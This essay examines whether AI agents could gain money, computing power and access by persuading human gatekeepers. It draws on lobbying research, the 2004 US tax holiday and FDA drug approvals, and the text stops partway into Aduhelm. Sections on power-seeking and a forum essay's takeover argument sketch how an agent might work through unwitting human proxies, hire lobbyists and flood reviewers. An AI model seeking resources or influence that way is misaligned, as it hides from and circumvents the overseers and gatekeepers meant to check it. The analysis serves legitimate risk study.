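# How AI systems could gain money, computing power and access by persuading human gatekeepers

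## Gatekeepers, resources and the ways of winning approval

People mostly need somebody's permission to get money, computing power, access to computer systems or favourable rules. A foundation officer approves a grant, a ministry licenses an export of chips, or a legislature passes a tax break. A gatekeeper is the person or body whose approval an applicant needs. Firms and interest groups have tried to persuade gatekeepers for well over a century, and economists and political scientists have studied their methods. AI agents, systems that pursue a goal over many steps using tools such as email, a browser or a wallet, can now write to the same people. The questions of whether these agents could gain resources by persuasion, and what would stop them, are much newer, and much of the evidence still comes from human lobbying.

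Accepting a code change is one of the smallest approvals a gatekeeper can give. Anyone may read an open-source program's code and propose changes, and the project's maintainers decide which to accept. A stranger might send a maintainer forty lines that make the program read dates faster. The maintainer sees the code, the stranger's explanation, the automatic test results and the stranger's earlier posts. The stranger knows much more, including who asked for the change, which odd cases nobody tried and what is coming next month. If the maintainer never answers, perhaps because of overwork, the change stays out. But inaction does not always produce the cautious outcome. Two large companies that notify the American government of a merger can generally complete it if the government does not step in during a waiting period, usually thirty days. They may therefore get their merger because the office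 reviewing it is overworked.

Persuasion means changing a gatekeeper's decision by communication. Bribery changes it by payment and coercion by threat, while hacking bypasses the decision by taking access without permission. Checking officials' bank accounts can expose bribery and a firewall can block hacking, but neither detects persuasion. Persuasion is honest if it leaves the gatekeeper with a true picture of what is being requested, and deceptive if the persuader creates a false one, either by lying or by withholding something the gatekeeper would obviously have wanted to know. These categories can overlap. A campaign donation that arrives alongside a policy briefing is partly an argument and partly something closer to a payment, and scholars of lobbying have disagreed for decades about which part influences the decision.

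### Three accounts of lobbying

When *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) reviewed the research on lobbying, interest groups were already spending over a billion dollars a year to lobby the US Congress. The two leading accounts of what that money did both fitted the facts badly.

One account treats lobbying as an exchange, typically of campaign contributions for votes. But no court will enforce such a bargain, so either party can take the benefit and back out. The sums are also surprisingly small. Hall and Deardorff cite Stratmann's estimates that farm groups bought votes by raising their contributions by only $180 during debate on the 1985 farm bill and $130 in 1990. Exchange also doesn't explain why think tanks and charities with no campaign money to offer get meetings and invitations to testify.

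In the information account, lobbyists know things that legislators don't, such as how voters in the district feel or what a bill would do. Lobbyists pass on whatever helps their cause, and legislators, knowing this, have to decide how much to believe. But legislators have plenty of other sources, including committee reports, colleagues, polls and trips home. And if lobbying were about changing minds, lobbyists should spend their time on undecided legislators, but they mostly concentrate on those who already agree with them.

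Hall and Deardorff's account helps explain that habit. They argue that a lobbyist helps a legislator's office get more done, rather than changing what the legislator wants. They call this help a "legislative subsidy". Legislators care about many issues and have few staff, while a lobbyist works on one issue full time and can supply the analysis, the draft amendment, the speech and a count of likely votes.

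The form of the subsidy affects how much the lobbyist's issue gains. To illustrate the paper's model with invented numbers, suppose an office has 100 hours of effort to spend, puts 20 into the lobbyist's issue, and would divide any extra time in the same proportion. If the lobbyist hands over 20 hours' worth of finished work, the office moves some of its own people onto other things, and the issue ends up with 24 hours while everything else gets 96. If the lobbyist instead matches each hour the office puts in, and the office still puts in its 20, the issue gets 40. The office may well move more hours across, because each hour it spends on this issue now yields two hours of work, while an hour spent on any other issue yields only one. Hall and Deardorff think real lobbying resembles the match, since an amendment is no use until a legislator's own staff take it up. It follows that lobbyists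 should help their strongest allies most, ignore their opponents and seldom lobby undecided legislators.

In a later paper, Hall and Miler extended the idea to regulators. They argued that lobbyists help sympathetic legislators intervene with an agency, and set out to test this on revisions of American clean air rules. The question is still unsettled. Foster (2021), in *Testing theories of lobbying*, warns that observing whether firms lobby friends or opponents is a poor way to distinguish between information and exchange theories, because outsiders rarely know well enough who the friends are. Ellis and Groll, in *Strategic Legislative Subsidies*, combine information and subsidy in a single model. Hall and Deardorff present their account as a complement to the older ones.

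### Capture

A regulator that receives help and arguments from one side for years may end up serving that side. This is usually called regulatory capture. The usual citation is the economist George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), although he never used the phrase. He argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation, which then operates "primarily for its benefit".

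Stigler thought that industries often prefer rules that keep out new firms to cash subsidies, because a subsidy would attract new firms that would take a share of it. His examples are industries in which firms needed a regulator's approval to operate. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not allowed any new trunk lines since its creation in 1938. Truckers were filing more than 5,000 applications a year for certificates to carry freight between states, while the number of licensed carriers fell steadily.

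Stigler's statistics were weaker than his examples. He found that states in the early 1930s allowed heavier trucks where railway hauls were longer, and attributed this to the railways' influence, since trucks competed with trains mainly over short distances. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, relay another explanation, that thinly populated states have longer hauls and also fewer people for heavy trucks to endanger. They add that Congress and the agencies deregulated airlines and trucking within a decade or so of the article, which would be surprising if industry controlled those rules.

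Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, therefore ask for a good deal more before anyone uses the word. On their definition, regulation must move consistently or repeatedly away from the public interest and towards the industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Someone who alleges capture should:

- offer an account of the public interest that argument or evidence could overturn
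- show that policy shifted away from it and towards the special interest
- show that the industry meant this to happen, and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift

An industry's gain from a rule is weak evidence of capture, because mistakes, coincidence or a good rule could have the same effect. Carpenter and Moss's best illustration is an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law behind the new federal railway commission. Olney wrote that such a body would take the railways' view more and more as it got older. The letter shows only that one observer with a stake in the matter expected capture, though scholars have quoted it ever since as proof that capture happened. Carpenter and Moss have doubts about the evidence even for the Civil Aeronautics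 Board, which is probably the American case closest to full proof.

Under their test, regulation can count as captured even if it leaves the public better off than no regulation would. They call capture strong when the public would be better off without the regulation, or when the only remedy is to replace the agency and its policy. They call it weak when the regulation still does some net good. In the book's closing chapter, Moss and Carpenter suggest that most regulatory systems, perhaps all, are weakly captured and that strong capture is far less common. The test's weakness is that it depends on the public interest, which nobody can observe directly. Carpenter later proposed in ProMarket that the public interest be inferred from the statutes Congress has passed, which at least gives both sides of an argument the same text to examine.

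### Why an AI system would ask, and in whose name

An AI system may seek resources for the ordinary reason that its operator told it to. For example, a company may have an agent raise funds or run a shop, which can involve asking people for money.

An AI system might also seek resources without being told to. Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that a sufficiently advanced system with almost any goal, even playing chess, would tend to acquire resources, because more computing power or money makes success more likely. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) generalised the point as instrumental convergence, the idea that very different final goals share many of the same intermediate steps. Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) narrows the argument to systems that make and carry out plans and understand the world well enough to see what power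 would get them. Even such a system won't necessarily go after a useful resource, because asking for it has drawbacks and training may have given the system reasons not to.

Critics doubt that such a system would get far. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor imagine a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with an important decision. This argument is good when the fault shows early, but weaker against a system that behaves well until it has something to gain. Narayanan and Kapoor treat that possibility as an engineering problem that developers can keep working on. In any case, a gatekeeper usually can't tell an agent following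 orders from one pursuing a goal of its own, since both send an application.

The application will usually be in the name of a person or company. In most legal systems an AI system is not a legal person, so it cannot hold a bank account, enter into a contract or register as a lobbyist. It needs a proxy, a person or firm that holds or requests the resource on its behalf, knowingly or not. An employee who pastes a model's budget request into a form and signs it is a proxy, and so is a company whose agent rents servers on the company card. Cryptocurrency loosens the requirement a little, because software can hold the key that controls the coins, but sellers of chips and server time generally want a named customer. The proxy can be held legally responsible, but it also hides the AI system from the gatekeeper, who sees a familiar kind of applicant.

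An AI agent's prospects as a lobbyist depend on how lobbying works. If it works by exchange, the agent needs money, which may be the very thing it lacks. If it works by information, the agent needs credibility. Hall and Deardorff note that attempts to deceive legislators are uncommon, partly because testimony and press releases put a group's aims on record and partly because lying can ruin a lobbyist. An agent acting through a proxy has no record of its own, and after being exposed it might return through a different proxy. If lobbying works by subsidy, the agent needs to provide labour such as research, drafting and vote counting, which AI systems can supply cheaply and in bulk. If Hall and Deardorff are right about legislatures, an AI agent could have influence there with ordinary powers of persuasion, provided it found officials who already wanted the same thing and did some of their work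 for them. This applies less well to a payments clerk, who has no agenda to subsidise, than to a tired maintainer with a long list of things to fix.

### Two views of whether it would work

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, a forum essay, argues that a modest edge in persuasion would be enough to gain power, since Lenin, Hitler and Bonaparte gained control of states with merely human abilities. An AI system could back many human proxies, drop those who fail and give more support to those who get ahead. It could also wait years for a crisis. The essay adds that some chatbot users already act in the chatbot's interest to the point of wrecking their own lives, and that the heads of AI companies would be especially valuable proxies because their products reach so many people and write so much code. Its author thinks faster routes to power exist and offers this one as a lower bound. Much of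 the argument's strength comes from the scale at which AI systems could operate. The philosopher Adam Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, expects that they could come to outnumber people and work inside military and economic systems.

The historical examples are all successes, though the author concedes that most people with such ambitions fail. The author answers that a portfolio spreads the risk, but that works only if each failure does little damage and goes unnoticed. The essay opens with a friend's opposing view that power is "mostly an efficient market", in which people notice a new trick and push back. If so, every exposed proxy makes the next one's job harder. A commenter suggests that the advantage may also even out if everyone gets the same persuasive tools.

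Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI capabilities to keep growing, probably without limit, but deny that capability automatically turns into power. Organisations test a system on small tasks before giving it large ones, and financial controls and safety regulation apply to important decisions. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, their September 2025 restatement, they write that many limits on AI systems' power "are (and should be) external to those systems", so a system cannot remove them by improving its own design. The phrase "and should be" makes this partly a recommendation. Their own examples are mixed. Regulators revoked the licence of the self-driving car company Cruise, which then fell behind its more careful rival Waymo, but they were slow to act on social media, where harm is hard to trace to a product.

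In Stigler's account of regulation, rivals and delay protect the public without anybody having to see through a clever argument. An industry doesn't get all it wants from the state because small firms win more than their market share would give them, outsiders get a say, and procedure takes time. One study he cites estimated that the cost and delay of federal review made gas sold across state lines 5 to 6 per cent more expensive than gas sold within a state.

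Narayanan and Kapoor prefer audits, monitoring and narrow access rights to having a human approve every action an AI system takes, since that person tends to start approving requests without scrutiny. They also predict that AI will not meaningfully outdo trained people at persuading others to act against their own self-interest. This forecast is narrow, because an official who grants a bad licence, or a maintainer who accepts a bad change, seldom gives up anything of their own at the time. The harm falls on the public or the program's users, often much later. The forecast could therefore hold even if gatekeepers kept approving things they should have refused.

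## The 2004 American tax holiday: what lobbying returned

In October 2004 the US Congress gave companies one year to bring home foreign profits at a tax rate of 5.25 per cent instead of the usual 35. Most companies that used this tax holiday disclosed in their audited accounts how much they brought back, so outsiders could, unusually, compare the cost of a lobbying campaign with what it won. The best-known estimate of the return is 22,000 per cent. If persuasion typically earned that much, an AI agent with a small budget could expect large gains from lobbying Congress.

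### How the holiday became law

At the time, the United States taxed its companies' worldwide profits, but taxed most foreign profits only when a company brought them home. *Watch What I Do, Not What I Say*, by Dharmapala, Foley and Forbes, gives the example of a company that earns $100 abroad and pays $20 of tax there. It owes another $15 in US tax, but only when it brings the money home. Companies with subsidiaries in low-tax countries therefore had good reason to leave their money there.

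Congress was reluctant to cut corporate taxes while it was paying for a war, but a trade dispute changed that. The World Trade Organization had ruled an American export subsidy illegal, and in March 2004 the European Union began charging a 5 per cent tariff on the goods concerned, which would rise by one percentage point a month until Congress repealed the subsidy. Repeal would also save the Treasury about $50 billion. *Return on political investment in the American Jobs Creation Act of 2004* (Chen, Gunny and Ramanna, 2014) describes how companies and their lobbyists began pitching ways to use the money. More than fifty multinationals, including Apple, Intel and Eli Lilly, formed a coalition to ask for the tax holiday, and a second coalition that included General Electric and Wal-Mart supported them. Exporters with little money abroad wanted a tax break for manufacturing at home instead,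 and Congress granted both requests.

The bill containing the holiday began as a way to settle the trade dispute, according to *The 2004 Corporate Tax and FSC/ETI Bill* (Brumbaugh, 2006). Legislators who wanted the tariffs gone had to vote for the holiday too, or hold up the whole bill. The Senate passed its version in May by 92 votes to 5.

Supporters in Congress said the holiday would create more than 500,000 jobs in two years. The law required each company to write a plan for investing the money in the United States, and the rules barred spending it on executive pay or share buybacks, but nobody had to track where the money went. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Repatriating Offshore Funds* (2011), a report by the majority party's staff, 843 companies brought home $312 billion, and the fifteen that brought home the most had cut 20,931 American jobs by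 2007. Those companies might have cut jobs anyway. Dharmapala and colleagues have better evidence, because they isolated the part of each company's repatriation that could be predicted from its tax position before the law. They found no increase in domestic investment, employment or research. Each extra dollar brought home was associated with an extra 60 to 92 cents in payments to shareholders, mostly through share buybacks. The companies could have done this without breaking any rule, by spending the repatriated dollars on wages they had already planned to pay and using the money this freed for buybacks.

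### Where the 22,000 per cent comes from

Alexander, Mazza and Scholz (2009), in *Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures*, collected the companies' disclosures by hand. They found 496 companies that had used the holiday, of which 476 gave enough detail to analyse. Of these, 93 had lobbied for the lower rate. The blog post *$283M Lobbying Cost; $62B Benefit; ROI = 22,000%* (2009) quotes their totals for the 93:

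- money brought home: $208 billion
- tax saved: $62.5 billion
- spending on lobbying: $282.7 million

Dividing $62.5 billion by $282.7 million gives about 221. Subtracting the dollar spent leaves a gain of $220 for each dollar, or 22,000 per cent. Mazza told the Christian Science Monitor (2009) that the estimate was, if anything, conservative, because it counted all the companies' spending on tax lobbying, not just what they spent on this law.

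The cost may well be overstated, but so is the benefit. The $62.5 billion is about 30 per cent of the $208 billion, which is almost exactly the gap between the two tax rates. The companies saved that much only if they would otherwise have brought all the money home and paid the full rate. Congress's official estimators, the Joint Committee on Taxation, thought that about $100 billion would have come home without the law, and put the net cost to the Treasury at only $3.3 billion over ten years. A company that wasn't willing to pay 35 cents in tax to bring a dollar home gained less than 29.75 cents from being allowed to do it for 5.25 cents. Suppose that a third of the lobbying companies' money would have come home anyway. The saving on that third would be about $20 billion, or $70 for each dollar of lobbying, and the gain on the rest would be above zero. The return would then be between 70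 and 220 to one, which is still enormous.

A bigger difficulty is that the 383 companies that did not lobby got the same tax rate. They brought home about $90 billion between them and spent nothing on lobbying, so the same calculation would give them an infinite return. The 93 companies that lobbied paid for a campaign that may have helped to pass a law that applied to everyone. Each company's return therefore depends on how much its contribution raised the chance of the law passing, which nobody has measured. Alexander and colleagues did find that companies that lobbied brought home more, even after allowing for size and industry, but companies with billions abroad also had more reason to lobby.

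Chen and colleagues tried to estimate the return on an additional dollar of lobbying rather than the average return. For companies with long-standing political ties and foreign operations, they measured how much each company's political spending rose in 2003 and 2004 compared with the previous two years. To separate the effect of lobbying from the effect of having a lot at stake, they used the politics of the member of Congress to whom each company had historically given the most. They reasoned that a company with a very conservative ally needs to spend less on tax lobbying because the ally already favours lower taxes. For the median company, another $1 million of lobbying was associated with about $32 million of tax saved.

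That is about a seventh of the famous figure, and Chen and colleagues say their method should produce an upper bound. The method assumes that the ally's politics are linked to how much money a company brings home only through lobbying. This is debatable, since industries differ both in their political allies and in how much money they keep abroad. The holiday's tax rate was also the same however much a company had spent on lobbying, so it is hard to see how spending an extra $1 million could have earned a company a further $32 million.

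### The second campaign

Both estimates are also based on a campaign that won. Within hours, a reader raised this objection in the first comment under the blog post, comparing the result to a lottery win and asking about the return on all lobbying dollars. In 2011 many of the same kinds of company tried again, which allows an unusually close comparison.

The new coalition, the Win America Campaign, included Apple, Cisco and Microsoft. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Win America Campaign* lists among its hired lobbyists a former congressman who had been his party's senior member on the House tax-writing committee, as well as former aides to several serving or recent members of Congress. Treasury & Risk (2012) reported that by April 2012 the coalition had suspended its lobbying after spending $760,000 over more than a year. That sum covers only the coalition's own payments, so it isn't comparable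 to the $282.7 million. The Institute for Policy Studies, which opposed the holiday, put the members' total at $50 million and counted 160 lobbyists.

Adding the $50 million spent on the failed second campaign to the cost of the 2004 campaign lowers the average return from about 221 to one, or 22,000 per cent, to about 188 to one. Nobody knows how many such campaigns failed, but it would take some 220 failures, each as expensive as the 2004 campaign, to cancel the gain from that one victory. The second campaign is more useful as evidence about why the first succeeded. Rich companies with well-connected lobbyists made nearly the same request twice and got opposite answers, so money and connections can't have been enough.

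Congress no longer had $50 billion to allocate, and no foreign tariff was forcing it to act. The Joint Committee on Taxation now estimated that the holiday would cost about $80 billion, according to the advocacy group Citizens for Tax Justice. The campaign's supporters published studies claiming that the holiday would raise money, but think tanks from the conservative Heritage Foundation to the liberal Center on Budget and Policy Priorities opposed it. Legislators could also look up what had happened to the promised jobs. According to a Bloomberg report quoted in *U.S. Repatriation Tax Lobbying Campaign Said to Disband* (2012), some Republicans preferred a permanent change to the tax system, and some Democrats worried about the lost revenue. One of the lobbyists also told Bloomberg, in a remark repeated in the blog post *Repatriation lobby disbands* (2012), that Congress had come to see the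 money held abroad as a way to pay for a general tax reform.

The companies kept trying to win another holiday. George, writing for MapLight, a group that tracks money in politics, found that the twenty corporations with the most to gain from one had spent $950 million on influencing the federal government since 2008, though that total covered many subjects. When Congress rewrote the tax code in December 2017, it gave the companies a reduced rate on the profits they had kept abroad. The 2011 campaign looks like a failure judged by its results up to 2012, but it may have contributed to the reduced rate five years later.

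### Small odds and large prizes

Most lobbying for change fails. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) followed 98 issues from 1999 to 2002, chosen at random from those that lobbyists said they were working on. About 60 per cent of the campaigns failed to change policy. The resources of the two sides explained less than 5 per cent of the difference between success and failure. Those who want to keep things as they are have a strong advantage, because a bill has to get through committees, two chambers and the president, and an opponent needs to stop it only once. For a proposed tax break, the default outcome (what happens if the gatekeeper does nothing) is that everyone goes on paying the tax.

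Kang (2015), in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, found even lower odds of enactment. Kang compared the text of every energy proposal in the Congress of 2007 and 2008 and sorted the proposals into 538 distinct policies. Congress enacted 45 of them, or 8.4 per cent, and 387 never got out of committee. Tracking policies instead of bills matters because a proposal can fail in one bill and pass in another. An extension of the solar tax credit failed with an energy bill and then became law as part of the bank bailout, much as the tax holiday had passed as part of a bill to settle a trade dispute.

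Kang then built a model in which four coalitions (coal, oil and gas, nuclear, and renewables) decide which policies to lobby on and how much to spend. On average, all their spending together changed a policy's chance of passing by about 0.05 percentage points. A coalition lobbying alone would have to spend $3 million or more to raise the chance by 1.2 percentage points. But the average policy was worth over $500 million to a coalition, so that increase would be worth over $6 million, about twice the spending. Lobbying can therefore be profitable even when it barely changes a policy's chance of passing. Kang estimates average returns of 137 to 152 per cent, far below 22,000 per cent.

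Some of that result comes from the model's assumptions. Lobbyists report their total spending but not their spending on each policy, so Kang assumed that each coalition spends until another dollar would return exactly one dollar in expected value. Because this assumes that companies don't spend too little, the model can't test whether they do. Chen and colleagues' estimate that the next dollar would return $32 implies that companies spend far too little.

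Since Gordon Tullock raised the question in the 1970s, economists have asked why, if political money earns so much, companies don't spend more until the returns fall. Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, who wrote in 2003 of "astronomically high average rates of return", concluded that campaign contributions mostly aren't investments. Individuals give most of the money, and they give more as they get richer, as they might to a museum. This explains lobbying less well, because companies pay for it out of their own budgets and presumably expect a return. The tax holiday suggests two other answers. A company that pays for a lobbying campaign shares any gains with every rival that didn't pay, and most such campaigns fail.

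There is some evidence that lobbying pays beyond the best-known cases. *Lobbying and Taxes*, which covers all US companies that publish accounts, reports that companies that spend more on lobbying in one year pay lower tax rates in the next. A 1 per cent rise in spending was associated with a fall of 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points in the tax rate. If that were literally true, a company could wipe out much of its tax bill by spending 20 per cent more on lobbying, so the direction of the relationship is more believable than its size.

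### What lobbyists sell

A company that hires a lobbyist may be buying knowledge of tax law, a drafted amendment, access to a senator, or help with fundraising. The same lobbyist usually provides all of these, so it is hard to tell what the client is paying for.

Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012), in *Revolving door lobbyists*, separated the value of lobbyists' contacts from the value of their knowledge. Many lobbyists used to work for a senator. When that senator leaves office, the lobbyist loses a contact in power but knows just as much about policy. They found that such lobbyists' revenue immediately fell by 24 per cent and did not recover, with a larger loss if the senator had been a senior one. So about a quarter of what these lobbyists earned came from a single relationship. The rest wasn't all payment for expertise, since they had other contacts.

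Kalla and Broockman's *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* tested how much being known as a political donor helps people get meetings with congressional offices. In the summer of 2013, CREDO Action, a liberal campaigning group, was seeking support for a bill to ban a chemical. It emailed 191 congressional offices, all of one party, asking each to meet about a dozen CREDO members who lived nearby and had given money to political campaigns. The emails to about a third of the offices, chosen at random, described these people as local campaign donors, and the other emails called them local constituents. None of the emails claimed that any of them had given to the member of Congress being contacted.

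About half the offices in each group agreed to some kind of meeting, but senior people attended more often when the office believed it was meeting donors. The member of Congress or the chief of staff came to 12.5 per cent of the requested meetings in that group, and to 2.4 per cent in the other. With the next rank of senior staff included, the figures were 18.8 and 5.5 per cent. These percentages are based on few meetings (about eight and three at the top level), although Kalla and Broockman calculate that chance would produce so large a gap less than one time in a hundred.

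This experiment provides unusually clean evidence. Kalla and Broockman point out that earlier studies couldn't tell whether politicians see people because they give, or whether people give to politicians who would have seen them anyway. But getting a meeting is far from getting a law passed. Only nine legislators signed on to the bill during the experiment, in equal proportions in the two groups, and it never came to a vote. Donors may also get no advantage where officials have less discretion. Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez, in *Do political donors have greater access to government officials*, sent public-records requests to local governments in five states and found no evidence that donors did better. The law requires offices to answer these requests, but they can choose whether to send the chief of staff to a meeting.

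### What an AI agent would need people for

Legislators are short of electoral support and useful information about policy, according to *Campaign Contributions and Access to Congressional Offices*. An AI agent could supply the information with little help, along with the research and drafting that Hall and Deardorff call a legislative subsidy. It could also watch every bill in Congress for one that might carry its proposal, and offer the same text again after each defeat. The multinationals succeeded in 2004 in good part because someone noticed that $50 billion was about to become available.

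At Kang's price of $3 million for 1.2 percentage points, a coalition breaks even on a policy worth $250 million. If AI agents did half the work for almost nothing, the break-even would fall to about $125 million, and many proposals that nobody lobbies for now would find a sponsor. Each would still be very likely to fail. Opponents would have the same tools, and the people reading the briefings would have no more time to read them.

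Lobbyists also have to convince officials that their information is right. In 2011 the Win America Campaign easily produced studies in its favour, but it couldn't get the Joint Committee on Taxation to agree with them. An AI agent that wrote fifty more would have had the same problem. In 2004 supporters' forecast of half a million jobs met much less resistance, though many economists doubted it at the time.

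An AI agent would have to hire people with political contacts. They would be easy to find, because American lobbyists must disclose the government posts they have held, and researchers at the Institute for New Economic Thinking have used machine learning to map the ties between lobbyists and senators from 2016 to 2024. But lobbyists must also disclose each client's name and business, so the filing would have to name the agent's proxy, and the lobbyist might never learn that the proxy's requests came from software. A well-connected lobbyist who did find out would have a reason to drop the client, since much of what lobbyists sell is the trust senators have in them.

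An AI agent would find it even harder to supply donations directly. American law forbids giving to a federal candidate in somebody else's name, and companies can't give to candidates from their own funds, so they rely on committees that collect money from employees and shareholders. But an agent that couldn't donate could do roughly what CREDO did. The group wrote to members who cared about the chemical and had already given to campaigns, and asked them to come to a meeting. It bought no access with its own money. An AI agent could write those emails and the ones to the congressional offices, and if its cause had real supporters, it wouldn't need to say anything false. It would still have to find about a dozen donors in each district who were willing to attend.

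## Thalidomide and Aduhelm: two drug applications to the same regulator

Unlike a legislator, who can vote for a tax break for any reason, a drug regulator has to justify its decisions with evidence, and most of that evidence comes from the company that wants to sell the drug. Two of the best-known decisions of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) went opposite ways. Between 1960 and 1962, one of its newest reviewers held out against a company that wanted to sell thalidomide, a sleeping pill that turned out to cause severe birth defects. In 2021, the agency approved Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug, although none of its outside advisers had accepted the main evidence for it.

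### Sixty days to object

In 1938, Congress first required companies to show that a drug was safe before selling it. The year before, a liquid medicine made with a chemical related to antifreeze had killed 105 people, as *The Role of the Food and Drug Administration in Drug Development* recounts. A company had to send the FDA an application describing the drug's chemistry, the animal tests and the trials in patients. If the FDA didn't object within sixty days, the company could start selling the drug, even if the reviewer had just forgotten. Frances Kelsey, the thalidomide reviewer, said in recollections published by the FDA that staff got a reminder on the fifty-ninth day, and that she understood the deadline had been missed once. About a dozen doctors reviewed the applications, several of them half-time.

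A reviewer who wasn't satisfied could write to the company that its application was incomplete, which restarted the sixty days. The letter had to list the deficiencies, and Kelsey thought it unfair to put an application aside and then object at the last minute. But a doctor, a chemist and a pharmacologist each reviewed the file, and an objection from any one of them was enough to declare it incomplete.

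Kelsey joined the FDA in August 1960 and received Merrell's thalidomide application about a month later. Her supervisors gave it to her because she was new and a sleeping pill looked easy. According to Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?*, she sent Merrell the first letter calling the application incomplete on 10 November. All three reviewers had found faults. Most of the thirty or so reports from doctors were closer to testimonials than to studies. The chemist, Lee Geismar, could read German and found mistakes in Merrell's translations of the original research. The pharmacologist, Jiro Oyama, asked how well the body absorbed the drug, since animals absorbed very little of it and might have tolerated large doses for that reason.

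Merrell's contact man, Joseph Murray, responded with phone calls, letters and visits. "Lobbying at the FDA could be done, but this took it up a notch," the historian John Swann says in UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe*. The company told Kelsey that it wanted the drug on sale before Christmas, when sedatives sold best. It argued that thalidomide was safer than barbiturates because people couldn't use it to kill themselves. In September 1961 Merrell brought doctors who had tested the drug to a meeting with the FDA. Kelsey thought the company had picked the ones who would back it. The doctors criticized the agency but stopped when someone asked whether thalidomide was safe in pregnancy, because nobody had the data.

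That question had come from Kelsey's own reading. Early in 1961 she found a letter in the British Medical Journal about patients who had developed a painful tingling in their arms and feet after taking thalidomide for some time. Murray had seen the letter too, but didn't mention it until she asked him. Kelsey reasoned that a drug that damaged adults' nerves within months might well harm a foetus exposed to it for longer. In the 1940s she had found that rabbit embryos couldn't break down quinine as adult rabbits do. Merrell's only study in pregnant women covered the last stage of pregnancy.

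On 30 November 1961 Murray told the FDA that the German manufacturer was withdrawing thalidomide because of a possible link with birth defects. Merrell formally withdrew its application the following March.

The news surprised Kelsey, who had suspected some harm to the foetus but had not imagined missing arms and legs. She called her objections largely theoretical. Merrell had already agreed to put warnings about pregnancy and nerve damage on the label, and it might have won approval if the news from Europe had come later. The law let Kelsey refuse the application without proving that thalidomide was dangerous, as long as she objected before each deadline, which she did for more than a year.

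The law also let companies give an unapproved drug to doctors for testing without asking the FDA. Merrell had named thirty or forty such doctors, but the full list, which the agency obtained in April 1962, had more than a thousand. The company had told many of them that approval was close and that they needn't bother much with records. The FDA eventually traced about seventeen affected children in the United States. Roughly half of their mothers had got the drug abroad, and the others from the supplies Merrell gave to doctors.

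### What the 1962 law changed

Senator Estes Kefauver already had a drug bill before Congress, aimed mainly at lowering prices, but it lacked support. *Orphans in the Market*, a history of policy on drugs for rare diseases, describes how the thalidomide scandal revived it. Congress dropped most of the price-competition measures and in October 1962 passed a law on drug safety and effectiveness.

Under the new law, the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, a company could not sell a drug until the FDA approved it. The agency had 180 days to approve an application or offer the company a hearing, but if it missed the deadline, the drug stayed off the market. Companies now had to show through well-controlled studies that a drug worked, whereas before they only had to show that it was safe. Before testing a drug on people, they also had to give the FDA safety information and tell it who would run the trials.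 Doctors running the trials generally had to get patients' consent.

These changes made the result depend less on who reviewed the file. In 1960, a busier or more trusting reviewer could have let thalidomide through by doing nothing. After 1962, a drug stayed off the market until the regulator approved it, and a company that wanted a faster answer had to produce better studies. Pestering the reviewer or sending in a great many applications became less useful. An AI agent that could write hundreds of plausible applications would have been a serious threat in 1960, when a dozen doctors worked to a sixty-day deadline, but under the new law it would only have lengthened the queue.

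A longer queue does harm too, because sick people wait for drugs that work. Campaigners made this complaint during the AIDS crisis, and since 1992 the FDA has had a quicker route, called accelerated approval, for serious diseases that lack good treatments. On this route a company can show that its drug improves a surrogate endpoint, a measurement such as a blood test or brain scan that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. After the drug is on sale, the company has to prove that patients do benefit. The FDA still refuses by default, and the company still bears the burden of proof. But the FDA decides which measurements count, so a company that can't prove that patients get better may still persuade the agency to accept a measurement that is easier to improve.

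### Two trials that disagreed

Aduhelm (aducanumab) is an antibody that clears amyloid plaques, which are protein deposits found in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Scientists disagree about to what extent the plaques cause the dementia. In 2015 the manufacturer, Biogen, began two large trials, EMERGE and ENGAGE, which compared low and high doses with a placebo in people with early-stage disease. It stopped both in March 2019 because an interim analysis predicted that they would fail. Six months later it announced that EMERGE had succeeded.

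A change in dosing helps explain this reversal. *Lessons Learned from Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer's Disease* (Heidebrink and Paulson, 2024) explains that the interim analysis assumed the drug's effect would be the same in both trials and constant over time. But Biogen had changed the rules partway through to allow some patients larger doses, so exposure to the drug differed between the trials.

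Clinicians scored patients from 0 to 3 on six abilities, including memory and judgement, for a total between 0 and 18. In EMERGE, patients on placebo got worse by 1.74 points on average over 18 months and those on the high dose by 1.35, a difference of 0.39 points, or 22 per cent. In ENGAGE, patients on the high dose got worse by 0.03 points more than those on placebo.

*Monoclonal Antibody Treatments for Alzheimer's Disease* also reports the margins of error. The EMERGE result is compatible with a benefit of 0.09 to 0.69 points, and the ENGAGE result with anything from a benefit of 0.26 to a harm of 0.33. Since the two ranges are about equally wide, a rough average of the trials is a benefit of 0.18 points, give or take 0.21, so the drug may have done a little good or none. The plaques shrank in both trials. Brain scans showed swelling in 35 per cent of patients on the high dose, about a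 quarter of whom had symptoms, most often headaches.

### Analysing the data with the applicant

In May 2019 Biogen's head of research discussed the stopped trials with Billy Dunn, the director of the FDA's neuroscience office, at a conference in Philadelphia. At a formal meeting in June the agency and the company agreed to analyse the data together. *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), a staff report on an 18-month inquiry by the House Oversight and Energy and Commerce Committees, counts at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges between the FDA and Biogen over the next year, or more than two a week. The FDA kept no complete record, so the full number is unknown. Biogen kept the minutes of the joint working group and emailed them to the agency.

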